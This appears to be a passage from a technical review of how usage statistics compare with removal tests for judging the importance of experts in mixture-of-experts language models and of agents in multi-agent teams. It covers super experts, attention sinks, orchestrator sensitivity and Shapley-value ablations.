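Frequency was ahead by 0.008 in the first row, but each mathematics score comes from a single run of the pruning method, so a gap that small means little. In the two largest models, frequency failed badly. Lasby and colleagues scored these models' experts on text that included records of software repair, so a mismatch between that text and the test doesn't obviously explain the failure. The choice of test also made a large difference. With a quarter of its experts removed by frequency, Kimi-K2 couldn't repair any software but still scored 0.604 on multiple-choice questions, compared with 0.780 for the full model. A multiple-choice test only compares the probabilities of given answers, while a repair requires the model to write a long series of correct tokens.

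The activation norm also favors frequently used experts, yet it kept Qwen3-Coder-480B at 0.536 where frequency alone brought the model to zero, so including frequency was not itself the problem. REAP, which leaves frequency out, did about as well. With a quarter of Kimi-K2's experts removed, the activation norm scored higher than REAP on tool use (0.652 against 0.635) and lower on coding (0.579 against 0.640). Including the size of an expert's output, which estimates the harm per use, made more difference than including frequency.

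Jaiswal and colleagues tested 16 criteria for choosing which Mixtral experts to remove, based on the experts' weights, usage, activations and gradients. Activation norm gave the best results, and they rank plain usage below both activation norm and gradient entropy, a measure of how varied the training signal to an expert is. One of their better criteria finds the two experts in a layer that share the most tokens and deletes the less-used one. With half of the experts removed, it gave a perplexity of 10.43, compared with 10.45 for gradient entropy and 9.99 for activation norm. Low usage was apparently a useful reason to delete an expert when another expert already processed similar tokens.

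A 2024 method by Muzio and colleagues, which Jaiswal and colleagues describe as counting heavily used experts, also did well. Removing half of Mixtral's experts lowered accuracy by 13.8 points with this method, 13.1 points with activation norm and 20.5 points with random choice. Jaiswal and colleagues took the 13.8 figure from the original paper because they had no code to reproduce it, so differences in test setup may explain part of the gap between it and the other two figures.

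### Counts from a single prompt

More recent work suggests that counts are more useful when they come from the text the model is processing. In *KEEP*, Kleinegger and Alistarh (2026) studied three models with 35 to 749 billion parameters and scored experts by saliency, their name for REAP's score. In Qwen3.6-35B, the half of the experts with the highest saliency on mathematics accounted for 93 percent of the saliency on mathematics but only 53 percent on creative writing, so no single ranking can serve both kinds of text well.

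KEEP lets the full model read the prompt, then chooses which experts to keep for writing the answer. Ranking experts by their saliency on the prompt captured more of the saliency in the answer than ranking them by frequency did. Both rankings were rather poor, however, because models use different experts for reading and writing. The quarter of experts with the highest saliency during reading overlapped by only 57 to 59 percent with the top quarter during writing.

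Kleinegger and Alistarh therefore trained a matrix T for each layer that converts the selection frequencies r on the prompt into predicted importance scores rT for the answer. Because T has an entry for every pair of experts, frequent use of one expert on the prompt can raise the predicted importance of another in the answer. With this conversion, frequency worked as well as saliency, and the chosen experts captured nearly as much saliency as a choice made in hindsight. The counts contained the necessary information, but using it required training on earlier prompts and answers. T predicts total scores over the whole answer rather than averages per use, so an expert can still score higher because the model uses it often.

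The benefit was large. The figures below are average scores on five tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming.

| Model | Full model | REAP, 75% removed | KEEP, 75% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 86.2 | 58.8 | 77.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 89.1 | 60.9 | 86.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 90.0 | 53.0 | 87.3 |

Part of KEEP's advantage comes from reading the prompt with all the experts. SlimWise also does this, but it writes every answer with the same experts, chosen by REAP. It scored 68.8 with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, so choosing new experts for each prompt accounts for about 17 of the 25 points between REAP and KEEP. The comparison of frequency with saliency is less direct evidence, because it used 24 recorded prompts and answers per model and measured captured saliency, not the quality of new answers.

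How much more often a model uses an expert on one subject than on others can also be informative. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, identified the neurons in the experts of six models that contributed most on each kind of text, such as medicine or code. Experts with more than their share of neurons specific to a subject also tended to receive more of that subject's tokens. The median rank correlation was 0.64 in OLMoE and 0.37 in Qwen1.5-MoE, two of the models in the audit. Part of this correlation arises because a neuron's score grows with each token its expert receives. After the researchers divided the scores by the number of those tokens, the correlations in the six models ranged from 0.16 to 0.38.

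### When the router's own choice is a good one

Using selection counts to measure an expert's importance means treating every selection as evidence that the token needed the expert. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the router's selections against alternatives. They took correct solutions that Qwen3-30B had written for difficult mathematics problems. At each token, they replaced the eight experts chosen in the last layer with 32 other sets of eight in turn, sampled from the router's 32 highest-scoring experts. They compared the probability the model assigned to the actual next token with each of the 33 sets, the original and the 32 alternatives.

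They grouped the tokens by the average probability under the 32 alternatives: above 0.9 (confident), between 0.5 and 0.9 (ambiguous), and 0.5 or less (fragile).

| Tokens | Share of all tokens | Probability with the router's set | Probability with the best set | Router's set was the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 78.7% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 51.9% |
| Ambiguous | 14.3% | 77.9% | 88.9% | 1.5% |
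| Fragile | 6.9% | 40.2% | 60.6% | 0.8% |

On confident tokens, the router's set was often the best of the 33, but the choice hardly mattered because nearly every set gave the right token a very high probability. These tokens would account for almost four fifths of the selections counted in this layer. On the tokens where the choice mattered, the router's set was rarely the best.

The gap of 20 percentage points on fragile tokens overstates how badly the router chose, because Yoon and colleagues identified the best set after seeing the results. Any single set would usually do worse than the best of 32 others. A set picked at random from the 33 would be the best 3 percent of the time and in the top ten 30 percent of the time. The router's set was the best less than 3 percent of the time but in the top ten 37 percent of the time, so on these tokens the router's choice was about as good as a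 typical alternative.

The results differed between models. In OLMoE, the set of experts the router chose was the best on 6.4 percent of fragile tokens and among the top ten on 59 percent, about twice the rates expected by chance. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, it was the best on only 0.6 percent of fragile tokens and 4.6 percent of confident ones. This fits the audit by Engmann and colleagues, in which a token's routing weights predicted harm only in OLMoE's last layer and not at all in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The two groups used different versions of the models and different texts, so the agreement is only suggestive.

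Yoon and colleagues explain the weakness by how routers learn. If sⱼ is the router's score for expert j and y is the layer's output, the gradient of the loss L with respect to that score is

∂L/∂sⱼ = gⱼ·∇L·(Eⱼ(x) − y) for a chosen expert, and 0 for all others,

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to y. Training raises a chosen expert's score if moving the layer's output towards that expert's output would lower the loss. An expert outside the chosen set gets no such signal, even if it would have done much better. Load balancing can lead the router to try neglected experts, but it doesn't compare their effects on a particular token.

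To see whether a router could do better with the same experts, Yoon and colleagues retrained only the last layer's router, less than 0.001 percent of the model's parameters, to make it more likely to select sets of experts that had given a lower loss. Qwen3-30B and GPT-OSS-20B then solved slightly more competition mathematics problems at most of the attempt counts tested. On the original solutions, the new router selected the best set for 1.9 percent of Qwen3-30B's fragile tokens, up from 0.6 percent, but the average probability of the right token at those positions fell from 37.5 to 35.0 percent. Because retraining changed which experts were selected for some tokens but didn't change the experts themselves, an expert's selection count can change while its abilities stay the same.

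## The few experts that a whole model relies on

In some models, a few experts matter far more than the rest. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025), Su, Li and colleagues removed three of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B by skipping them whenever the router selected them. Perplexity on encyclopedia text rose from 8.70 to 59.86, so the typical probability of the right token fell by a factor of almost seven. Removing three random experts instead gave a perplexity of 8.71, or 8.70 when the random experts came from the same layers as the original three. Su and colleagues call the original three, and similar experts in other models, super experts.

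### How to find them

The last step inside an expert is the down-projection, a matrix that converts the expert's internal activations into its output vector. For each expert e in layer l, Su and colleagues recorded a(l,e), the largest absolute value that this matrix produced anywhere in a sample of text. An expert counts as a super expert if

a(l,e) > the 99.5th percentile of all these values,

a(l,e) > one tenth of the largest value in the model, and

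l is a layer in which massive activations form.

Massive activations are a few values in the running vector that can be up to 100,000 times as large as the others. The rule uses only measurements from an ordinary run, so a(l,e) is itself a usage statistic. Because a(l,e) is a maximum, a single extreme output is enough to flag an expert, even one the router rarely selects.

| Model | Experts | Super experts | Layers | Largest output value |
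|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 744 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 1,782 | 2 | 3, 4 | 1,424 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 256 | 1 | 1 | 5,600 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15,677 | 10 | 8 to 35 | 616 |

In Qwen3, the third-largest value was 430 and the fourth was 63.5, so the exact cutoff hardly matters. In DeepSeek-R1, the tenth-largest value was 67.0 and the cutoff was 61.6, so a slightly stricter rule would have found fewer super experts. Su and colleagues varied the thresholds for the other three models and always found the same number of super experts. The same experts qualified on English, Chinese, mathematical and programming text, and in the base and fine-tuned versions of each of those three models.

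The condition on layers is needed because some experts in the final layers also produce extreme values. Removing three of these experts from Qwen3's last layer left perplexity at 8.71. Very large outputs can therefore identify candidates, but a removal test has to confirm that the model depends on them.

Some models have no super experts. In *What We Keep of What We Forget*, Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026) applied the detection method to three models and recovered the two super experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite but found none in OLMoE or Moonlight. A variant that ignores the absolute size of the values flagged one expert in OLMoE, but removing that expert lowered average accuracy on nine benchmarks by only 0.17 percentage points, within the margin of error. Some newer designs also counteract the mechanism that makes super experts important. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers*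 (2026), Qwen3-Next uses gated attention to weaken attention sinks, and LongCat-Flash adds training-loss terms that suppress sinks and massive activations.

### From the first token to the attention sink

In Qwen3, the routers in layers 1, 2 and 3 give exceptionally high scores to experts 68, 92 and 82, respectively, when they process the first token of a text. They spread their scores much more evenly for other tokens. Each of the three experts has an unusually influential weight in its down-projection, and all three weights write to the same coordinate of the running vector, number 940 of 2,048. The value at that coordinate therefore grows over the three layers and persists through almost all later layers. Su and colleagues found that removing one of these super experts eliminated its contribution to this massive activation, and that removing all three eliminated the massive activations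 completely.

Before each attention layer, the model normalises the running vector by dividing it by the root mean square of its coordinates. If one coordinate is 700 and the other 2,047 are all 1, the root mean square is about 15.5, so the smaller coordinates shrink to about 0.06. Su and colleagues found that the first token has unusually short query, key and value vectors but still attracts most of the attention, which makes it an attention sink.

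Removing the three super experts reduced the attention on Qwen3's first token by about 90 percent or more across the layers. The heads then had no token they could attend to harmlessly, as in Barbero and colleagues' small models without their opening marker.

In another test, Su and colleagues removed only the influential weights from each expert. When asked to solve 3x + 7 = 25, Qwen3 began correctly and then repeated one phrase over and over. This is a single example, but it suggests that the damage comes from losing the extreme value rather than the experts' other computations.

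Su and colleagues skipped the super experts for every token routed to them, so their results combine any harm at the first token with any harm elsewhere. Skipping the experts only at the first token in one test, and only at the other tokens in another, would separate the two. Given the mechanism, most of the harm probably comes from the first token.

### The size of the damage depends on the test

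The next table gives average scores on each model's set of benchmarks before and after removing its super experts, along with perplexity on encyclopedia text. "Thinking" means the model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Model | Average score | After removal | Perplexity | After removal | Rise in loss, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, without thinking | 70.22 | 55.00 | 8.70 | 59.86 | 1.93 |
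| Qwen3, thinking | 69.37 | 4.02 | 8.70 | 59.86 | 1.93 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 60.27 | 43.90 | 6.31 | 10.75 | 0.53 |
| Mixtral-8×7B | 67.84 | 49.38 | 3.84 | 6.23 | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 75.64 | 1.81 | 3.33 | 5.18 | 0.44 |

DeepSeek-R1 had the smallest rise in loss and the lowest score after removal. It could no longer solve any problem from two mathematics competitions, where it had previously solved 79 and 66 percent. The damage would look moderate from perplexity alone, since the typical probability of the right token fell only from 0.30 to 0.19.

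A perplexity test gives the model the correct text up to each token, so mistakes don't build up as they do when the model writes its own answer. DeepSeek-R1 typically repeated itself until it reached the maximum length. It scored 5 percent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each. Guessing would be expected to score 25 percent, so the model probably never reached a usable answer on most questions.

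The same contrast appears within Qwen3. When its super experts were removed, its score on an easy set of multiple-choice science questions fell only from 80 to 76 percent, but its score on school mathematics problems fell from 90 to 42 percent. With thinking switched on, its score on harder mathematics problems fell from 88 to 1.4 percent.

Su and colleagues suggest that super experts may help a model recognise where a text should end. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool for separating the features that a network represents, on Llama-3.2-1B. Features linked to the model's influential weights responded strongly to the end-of-text marker. This evidence is only indirect, because Llama-3.2-1B has no experts.

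The DeepSeek-R1 result also has a problem with its controls. Five of its ten super experts are shared experts, which process every token. Each layer has only one shared expert among 257, so a random selection would include almost none. Su and colleagues' random removals therefore took away much less computation than removing the super experts did. Removing ordinary shared experts from other layers would be a better comparison. The results for Qwen3 and Mixtral don't have this problem because those models have no shared experts.

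Ali and colleagues found an even larger gap between measures in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Removing only expert 54 in layer 3 raised perplexity from 9.45 to 9.76, or 0.03 nats per token, yet average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 5.2 points lower than after removing another expert from the same layer. Removing both super experts lowered average accuracy by 8.9 points compared with a similar control. In this experiment, the router could send tokens to another expert in place of the missing one, but the damage remained, so the other experts were poor substitutes.

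### How often routers select super experts

Su and colleagues report the router's scores for super experts but not how often the router selects them. That frequency depends almost entirely on the tokens after the first. In a text of 2,048 tokens, an expert selected only at the first token has a selection frequency of 0.05 percent, compared with an average of 6.25 percent for the experts in a Qwen3 layer.

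Ali and colleagues pruned half of the experts in each layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, testing eight criteria for choosing which to delete. Only selection frequency deleted expert 54 in layer 3, a super expert. This expert was therefore in the less-used half of its layer on the general text they used, although it may not have been especially rarely used. Restoring it to the two models pruned by selection frequency raised their average accuracy by 5.5 and 5.3 points. This closed 91 and 83 percent of the gap to models pruned with MoNE, a criterion that multiplies selection frequency by how much an expert's output varies.

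A single expert thus accounted for most of selection frequency's weakness in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Selection frequency also did 7.6 points worse than MoNE in OLMoE, which has no super experts, so such experts can't explain the weakness in every model. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) reports that keeping only the most-used three quarters of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's experts lowered performance on mathematics by more than 10 percent. Losing expert 54 could have contributed to that drop if it was in the deleted quarter.

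Super experts in other models may be used more often. Half of DeepSeek-R1's super experts are shared experts, which are always active. In Qwen3-30B, Lasby and colleagues removed the half of the experts that the router selected least often, with little harm to the model's mathematics. Su and colleagues did far more damage by removing only its three super experts, so the router probably selected those three often enough on Lasby and colleagues' text for them to survive the pruning.

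Rarely used experts can also become important when the prompt changes. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) adapted frozen models to a classification task by optimising their prompts or adding learned vectors to the context. They then pruned experts and found that the adapted models depended on some experts that the router rarely selected. These dependencies differed between adaptation methods.

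### Why the routing audit did not detect them

In their audit, Engmann and colleagues could remove most of a token's active experts from OLMoE's early layers with little effect on average loss. This doesn't contradict the importance of super experts in early layers, because Ali and colleagues found none in OLMoE, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen in a model that has them.

The audit tested DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but only in layers 1, 7, 13, 20 and 26, and the super experts are in layers 3 and 4. These layer numbers are comparable because Engmann and colleagues call the model's first layer, which has no experts, layer 0, and Ali and colleagues number the remaining layers from 1 to 26. Ali and colleagues also found the super experts in layers 3 and 4.

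Testing layer 3 with the same method would probably not have revealed expert 54 either. The audit removed an expert at one token and measured the loss only on the prediction made there. Removing a super expert at an ordinary token leaves the massive activation at the first token intact. Removing it at the first token destroys the sink, but the harm falls on later predictions because the first token can attend only to itself.

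The total harm to those predictions can be very large. If Qwen3's loss rises by 1.93 nats per token, the rise over a 2,000-token text is about 3,900 nats. If the missing experts do all their damage through the first token, almost all of that rise comes from losing one use of each expert. In the formula for total harm, the selection frequency p is then tiny and the harm per use c is very large. Measuring c only at the first token would miss nearly all of the harm.

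When pruning all of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, it matters which experts are deleted. Whether one expert in layer 3 was deleted or kept changed average accuracy by more than 5 points.

### The standing committee

Some heavily used experts also appear to be important, including the "standing committees" described in *The Illusion of Specialization*. To identify the committee in each layer, Wang, Xu and colleagues grouped the subjects of MMLU into nine areas, such as physics and law, and recorded the router's average weight for each expert at the last token of the prompt. An expert was a candidate if it ranked among the top k in more than 80 percent of the areas, where k is the number of experts the model uses per token. The committee consisted of the candidates with the best combinations of high average rank and low variation between areas.

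Each layer's committee had one to five experts. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 experts received 70.5 percent of the routing weight. Routing was less concentrated in OLMoE, where no layer's committee received more than 44 percent.

Wang and colleagues tested whether DeepSeek-V2-Lite depended on its committees by setting the routing weights of one layer's committee to zero, scaling up the remaining weights and giving the model MMLU questions.

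| Layer with its committee removed | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 58% | 3% |
| 1 | 19% | 46% | 35% |
| 3 | 17% | 50% | 33% |
| 10 | 9% | 55% | 36% |
| 19 | 7% | 56% | 37% |
| 26 | 3% | 59% | 38% |

These large drops suggest that the model depends on the committees, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare removing the committees with removing random experts or other experts that the model uses equally often. Suitable comparisons may exist within the same layers. In layer 3, experts 1 and 9 were active in all nine subject areas but didn't qualify for the committee. Removing them would help show whether committee members matter more than other frequently used experts.

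The scores are also strangely low. MMLU questions have four options, so a model that had lost its knowledge but still answered would get about 25 percent right by guessing. With the committee removed from layer 26, only 5 percent of the answers given were correct. The removal may have disrupted how the model writes its answers, or biased it towards certain options, instead of removing knowledge.

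Scaling up the remaining weights could account for some of the damage. Ali and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V2-Lite was trained without rescaling the selected experts' weights to sum to 1. When they pruned the model and rescaled the surviving weights, it did 0.8 to 8.5 points worse than when they kept the original scale. Removing a committee that holds 70.5 percent of the weight and restoring the original total multiplies the other weights by about 3.4. In layer 10, where one expert holds 23.6 percent, the factor is only 1.3, but accuracy fell to 9 percent. Rescaling therefore seems unlikely to explain all the damage.

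The committees also depend more on the type of text than the claim of domain invariance suggests. Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis on web text in ten languages and listed the committees for 14 layers of DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Only 8 of the 32 experts in the MMLU committees for those layers are also in the web-text committees. One possible reason is that multiple-choice prompts on different subjects often end with the same words, and the analysis covers only the routing at the end.

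None of the super experts in Qwen3 or DeepSeek-V2-Lite belongs to the MMLU committee of its layer. For Qwen3, the committee lists number layers from 1 and Su and colleagues number them from 0, so the layer numbers must be shifted by one to match. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, both use 1 for the first layer with experts, so no shift is needed. Shifting by one there would wrongly make the super expert in layer 4, expert 38, look like the sole member of the committee in layer 5.

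Both groups can be important even though they don't overlap, because committees are identified from routing at the end of a prompt, while super experts do their decisive work at the beginning. Importance can also vary among a layer's busiest experts. *Ban&Pick* (2025) reports an experiment on DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat that added each layer's three most frequently selected experts, one at a time, to the router's normal choices. Adding three of the most helpful ones together raised accuracy on a language-understanding benchmark from 71.67 to 74.39 percent, while most of the others had little effect. The helpful experts were chosen by their scores on the same benchmark, so the gain may be partly luck. The experiment also tested only whether using these experts more helps, so it doesn't show whether the model needs them.

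Usage logs would be more informative about super experts if they recorded selections for the first token separately. A count over all tokens mixes that one decisive selection with thousands of others. In Qwen3, a first-token count would narrow the candidates in each layer to the eight experts that process that token, and researchers could then use the size of those experts' outputs to pick the few worth removing in a test.

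## Which models and subagents an agent team depends on

An agent team divides its work among whole language models, so it has far fewer parts than a mixture-of-experts model. Researchers can remove each agent from a team of five in turn and rerun the team, which is rarely practical with thousands of experts. But every run costs money, and removing one agent changes what the others read. Usage is also less clearly defined, because a developer can measure it by an agent's calls, messages or tokens, or by the probability that an orchestrator picks the agent.

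### Ten models under a trained orchestrator

Ghosh and colleagues compared usage with a measure of influence in a team of ten expert models, using a method called INFORM. The ten are copies of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, run at different temperatures (a setting for how randomly a model picks its words). A trained orchestrator chooses which model works first and which continues. Before choosing, it reads the first 512 tokens of each model's draft, and a frozen encoder turns each draft into a vector. Ghosh and colleagues trained the orchestrator for five epochs (passes through the training data) and tested it on school mathematics (GSM8K), short programming problems (HumanEval) and MMLU.

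For each question x, the orchestrator computes a table C(x). The entry Cᵢⱼ is the weight it gives to model j as the successor of model i, and each row sums to 1. The usage statistic is incoming routing mass,

uⱼ(x) = Σ Cᵢⱼ(x), summed over all models i except j.

Ghosh and colleagues compare it with the orchestrator's sensitivity to each model's draft,

Iᵢ(x) = ‖∇ log P(i | x)‖,

where P(i | x) is the probability of selecting model i and the gradient is with respect to hᵢ. If Iᵢ is large, a small change in the model's draft would strongly change its chance of selection.

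They conclude that frequently chosen models are often hubs, which receive handoffs from many other models but have little influence, while rarely chosen models can be critical. In their example, an orchestrator already has a finished program but keeps calling a second model, which only appends comments such as "End of function definition".

The table summarises their evidence. The first column of figures gives the rank correlation between routing mass and sensitivity across the ten models. The next two show how far the orchestrator's routing moved, measured by KL divergence, when they masked one model so that the orchestrator could not pick it. KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows the more they differ.

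| Benchmark | Rank correlation, average (range over epochs) | Most sensitive model masked | Most frequent model masked | p-value, paired t-test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.44 (0.38 to 0.47) | 1.38 | 0.11 | 0.0065 |
| MMLU | 0.34 (0.15 to 0.65) | 2.37 | 1.40 | 0.27 |
| HumanEval | 0.23 (0.15 to 0.32) | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.022 |

Ghosh and colleagues call the correlations weak and inconsistent, but all 15 are positive. Only one is statistically significant, which is unsurprising because a rank correlation across ten models must reach about 0.65 to pass the usual threshold. A correlation of 0.44 has a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly −0.26 to 0.84, so the data are consistent with either no relationship or a strong one. The five epochs add little certainty because they are snapshots of one orchestrator during training, not independent trials.

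Incoming routing mass is also an imperfect measure of usage. It gives every row of C equal weight, including the rows of models that the orchestrator rarely calls, and it leaves out the first call on each problem. In a related test on HumanEval with models assigned to five roles, the orchestrator averaged 1.44 calls per problem, so about 70 percent of its calls were first calls.

A different weakness of the sensitivity measure is that it may understate the influence of models the orchestrator picks confidently. If the orchestrator converts scores into probabilities with a softmax, the gradient of log P(i | x) with respect to model i's own score is proportional to 1 − P(i | x). That factor is 0.7 for a model with a 30 percent chance of selection and 0.01 for a model with a 99 percent chance. A model that the orchestrator confidently picked every time could therefore appear to have almost no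 influence, even if it wrote every answer. This effect alone would weaken the measure's correlation with usage. The problem would not arise if Ghosh and colleagues used the raw scores instead of the log-probabilities, as one passage suggests.

Masking is a real intervention, but its results differ between benchmarks. On GSM8K, masking the most sensitive model disrupted routing far more than masking the most frequent one. On HumanEval, masking the most frequent model disrupted routing more, so routing mass was the better guide there. On MMLU, the results for the most frequent model varied too much between epochs to support a conclusion. Ghosh and colleagues' Wilcoxon tests gave p = 0.0625 for both GSM8K and HumanEval, which is the lowest value a two-sided test can give with five pairs. These results therefore show only that, within each benchmark, the difference had the same sign in all five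 epochs.

The size of a change in routing also doesn't establish how much the answers change. Sensitivity measures how much a model's draft affects selection, so a test that measures changes in selection favors it. Masking the most sensitive model lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on GSM8K, 3.4 on HumanEval and 5.8 on MMLU. HumanEval lost more accuracy than GSM8K although its routing changed much less. Ghosh and colleagues give no accuracy figures for masking the most frequent model, so the reported results don't establish which of the two models the team's answers depended on more.

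The intact team's GSM8K score works out to 73.2 percent, although a single copy of the DeepSeek model scored 90.0 percent in another test. Three of the team's four copies of Llama ran at the same near-zero temperature, so they would have written almost identical text, and masking one would leave two others to replace it.

Ghosh and colleagues also examined a cascade, in which three models answer in a fixed order until one is confident enough to stop. The first model runs on every question because of its position, so its call count doesn't measure its value. It also ended most runs. The decision to stop was most sensitive to a later model, but it was similarly sensitive to another model, and skipping that model caused only minor disruption. In this cascade, neither stopping frequency nor sensitivity reliably predicted the effect of removing a model.

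A later version of *Disentangling Causal Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration* used more cautious wording and replaced "Causal" in the title with "Intrinsic". According to that version, the gradient captures local sensitivity and does not guarantee what an intervention would do. "Intrinsic" may still mislead readers, because the measure depends on the orchestrator as much as on the model it scores.

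### Removing, replacing or improving an agent

In *Agents That Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured effects on task success using GPT-5.4 agents on four benchmarks: PlanCraft (crafting items in a Minecraft-like game), WorkBench (office tasks), BrowseComp-Plus (research questions over a fixed set of documents) and LiveCodeBench (competition programming). Each team had four or five workers with different roles.

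Each team was arranged in four ways. In an independent team, the workers attempt the task separately and the system returns the first successful attempt. In a decentralised team, the workers share findings after each round. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns subtasks and writes the final answer, and the workers communicate only with it. A hybrid team also has an orchestrator, but its workers can talk to each other as well.

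Lu and colleagues treat the question of who matters as a cooperative game. An agent's score is

φᵢ = Σ w(S)·[v(S with i) − v(S)], summed over sets S that do not contain agent i,

where v(S) is the team's average success after the researchers have changed every agent in S. The set S contains the changed agents, whereas in the earlier Shapley formula it contained the agents present. A negative score therefore means that changing the agent hurts the team. The weights w decide which combinations count. Leave-one-out gives all the weight to the empty set, and Shapley values spread it over every combination.

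Researchers can remove an agent, ask a judge model to imagine its removal, run its role on a different model, or improve its prompt. Lu and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, for the model swap.

By Shapley value, removing an agent lowered success in 91 percent of the combinations of agent, benchmark and layout. Removing the orchestrator lowered success the most in every centralised and hybrid team, with values from −0.16 to −0.34. Replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-OSS-120B as the orchestrator's model changed success by only −0.04 to +0.03, so these teams depended on having an orchestrator but very little on which of the two models ran it.

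Removal has a large effect partly because of how the teams work. The orchestrator in a centralised team is the only agent that can assign subtasks and combine the results, so the team may fail without it even if its plans are poor. The coder in the LiveCodeBench team was similarly important because it was the only agent with a tool for writing the solution. Its removal score was −0.62 in the independent team and −0.64 in the decentralised team. Running the coder on the other model also lowered success in every layout, so its ability mattered as well as its access to the tool.

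An essential agent may have little room for improvement. A better prompt for the coder raised success by only 0.02 to 0.03. Choosing which agent gets a new prompt by removal score gave an average success rate of 44.2 percent across the benchmarks, compared with 48.0 percent when choosing by the measured effect of a new prompt.

Some agents used resources without helping. Lu and colleagues ranked agents by leave-one-out, removed the one whose removal looked most beneficial, and tested the smaller team on 200 new tasks. The success rate stayed the same or rose in 12 of 16 combinations of benchmark and team layout. On WorkBench, it rose by 3.5 percentage points while token use fell by 26.5 percent. On BrowseComp-Plus, teams whose agents communicated did 1 to 4 points worse after the removal. These results are compatible with the finding above that most removals were harmful, because Shapley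 values also count a worker's effect in very small teams, where an extra worker is more likely to help.

Token counts also depend on which model fills a role. When Lu and colleagues ran one to three of the WorkBench agents on GPT-OSS-120B, success rose by 1.5 to 6.5 points and total token use rose by 19 to 73 percent. The roles were unchanged, so switching models could by itself change an audit's ranking of agents by token use.

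### Asking a judge to imagine the removal

Rerunning a team with each agent removed in turn takes a lot of compute, so some researchers use a language model to predict the results instead. Lu and colleagues compared judge models' predictions with real runs. On PlanCraft, the judges were wrong in 30 to 52 percent of cases, mostly because they predicted success when the reduced team failed.

A judge can be badly wrong about success rates and still put the reduced teams in roughly the right order. For centralised PlanCraft teams, GPT-5.4's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the real results but an R² of −39. A negative R² means the predictions were worse than always guessing the average. GPT-5.4 was no better than the smaller GPT-5-mini. Asking the judge to follow a detailed rubric, revise its answer or vote over several attempts did not consistently help.

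The judges did best when a team's structure made the answer obvious. In independent LiveCodeBench teams, they generally recognised that nothing would work without the coder, and their R² was between 0.79 and 0.96. In independent BrowseComp-Plus teams, they ranked the combinations almost backwards, with correlations from −0.72 to −0.77. Actual success rates there were uniformly low, so the true order may have been mostly noise, but the judges still predicted rates of 20 to 50 percent.

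Covering every combination of agents on PlanCraft cost an average of $6.70 per layout with a judge's predictions and $264.47 with real removals. But when Lu and colleagues removed an agent based on the judge's scores, success fell in 11 of 16 pairs of benchmark and layout. A judge could help narrow down which agents to test, but its predictions cannot replace the tests.

### One agent at a time or every combination

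For a team with an orchestrator and five workers, leave-one-out requires seven runs of the test set, one with the full team and one without each agent. Shapley values require 63, one for every combination of at least one agent. Lu and colleagues report that leave-one-out found the key agents about as well as Shapley values did, using 2.2 to 11.9 times fewer tokens. The largest reduction was in tests that replaced models on WorkBench. In tests that removed agents, leave-one-out used only 2.2 to 3.3 times fewer tokens, because many of the extra combinations in a Shapley calculation are small teams that use few tokens.

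The leave-one-out and Shapley rankings had an average correlation of 0.82 for removal and about 0.65 for replacement. To see whether the differences mattered, Lu and colleagues changed agents one by one in each ranking's order and averaged the team's success over all steps. These averages differed by only 0.004 on average, compared with a typical value of 0.38. This comparison makes the rankings look somewhat more alike than they are, because every sequence of changes starts with the same full team and ends with the same fully changed one.

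Leave-one-out works best when one agent is indispensable, because any method will then rank that agent first. When Lu and colleagues recalculated the Shapley values with the indispensable agent always present, agreement about the remaining agents fell by an average of 0.11.

Leave-one-out scoring works poorly when agents can replace each other. The WorkBench team had two identical agents for customer records and email, and adding the second brought no benefit. Leave-one-out gave most of the team's agents scores near zero, while Shapley values showed that they helped in smaller teams. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.10 in decentralised WorkBench teams. Someone who wants to remove a single agent can use the leave-one-out score, but should measure again before removing a second.

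### What the remaining agents read

Removing an agent from a team may leave the others reading a conversation unlike any they would normally see, whereas removing an attention head leaves the rest of the network running the same computation on changed numbers. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) work out how much this difference can distort estimates of a message's value. They study teams that communicate through a trace, a written record of everything the agents have produced.

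Suppose researchers replace an agent's message with an empty one. Let V(o) be the team's expected final score when a later agent reads o, and let B be the average of V with the first agent present minus the average with it removed. Chen and colleagues prove that

|B| ≤ osc(V) × TV.

The oscillation osc(V) is the difference between the highest and lowest values of V. The total variation distance TV is the largest difference between any event's probabilities in the two situations, so it lies between 0 and 1. If the later agent reads the message word for word, TV is at least 1 minus the probability that the first agent would have written an empty message anyway. If the first agent never writes an empty message, TV is 1, and the bound depends only on how much the final score varies with what the later agent reads.

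In an invented example, a planner writes a good plan half the time and a poor plan otherwise. The team succeeds with probability 0.8 after a good plan, 0.6 after a poor plan and 0.5 with no plan. Its average success probability with the planner is 0.7, so B = 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. The bound is (0.8 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.3. More runs would make the estimate of B more precise but not bring B closer to zero.

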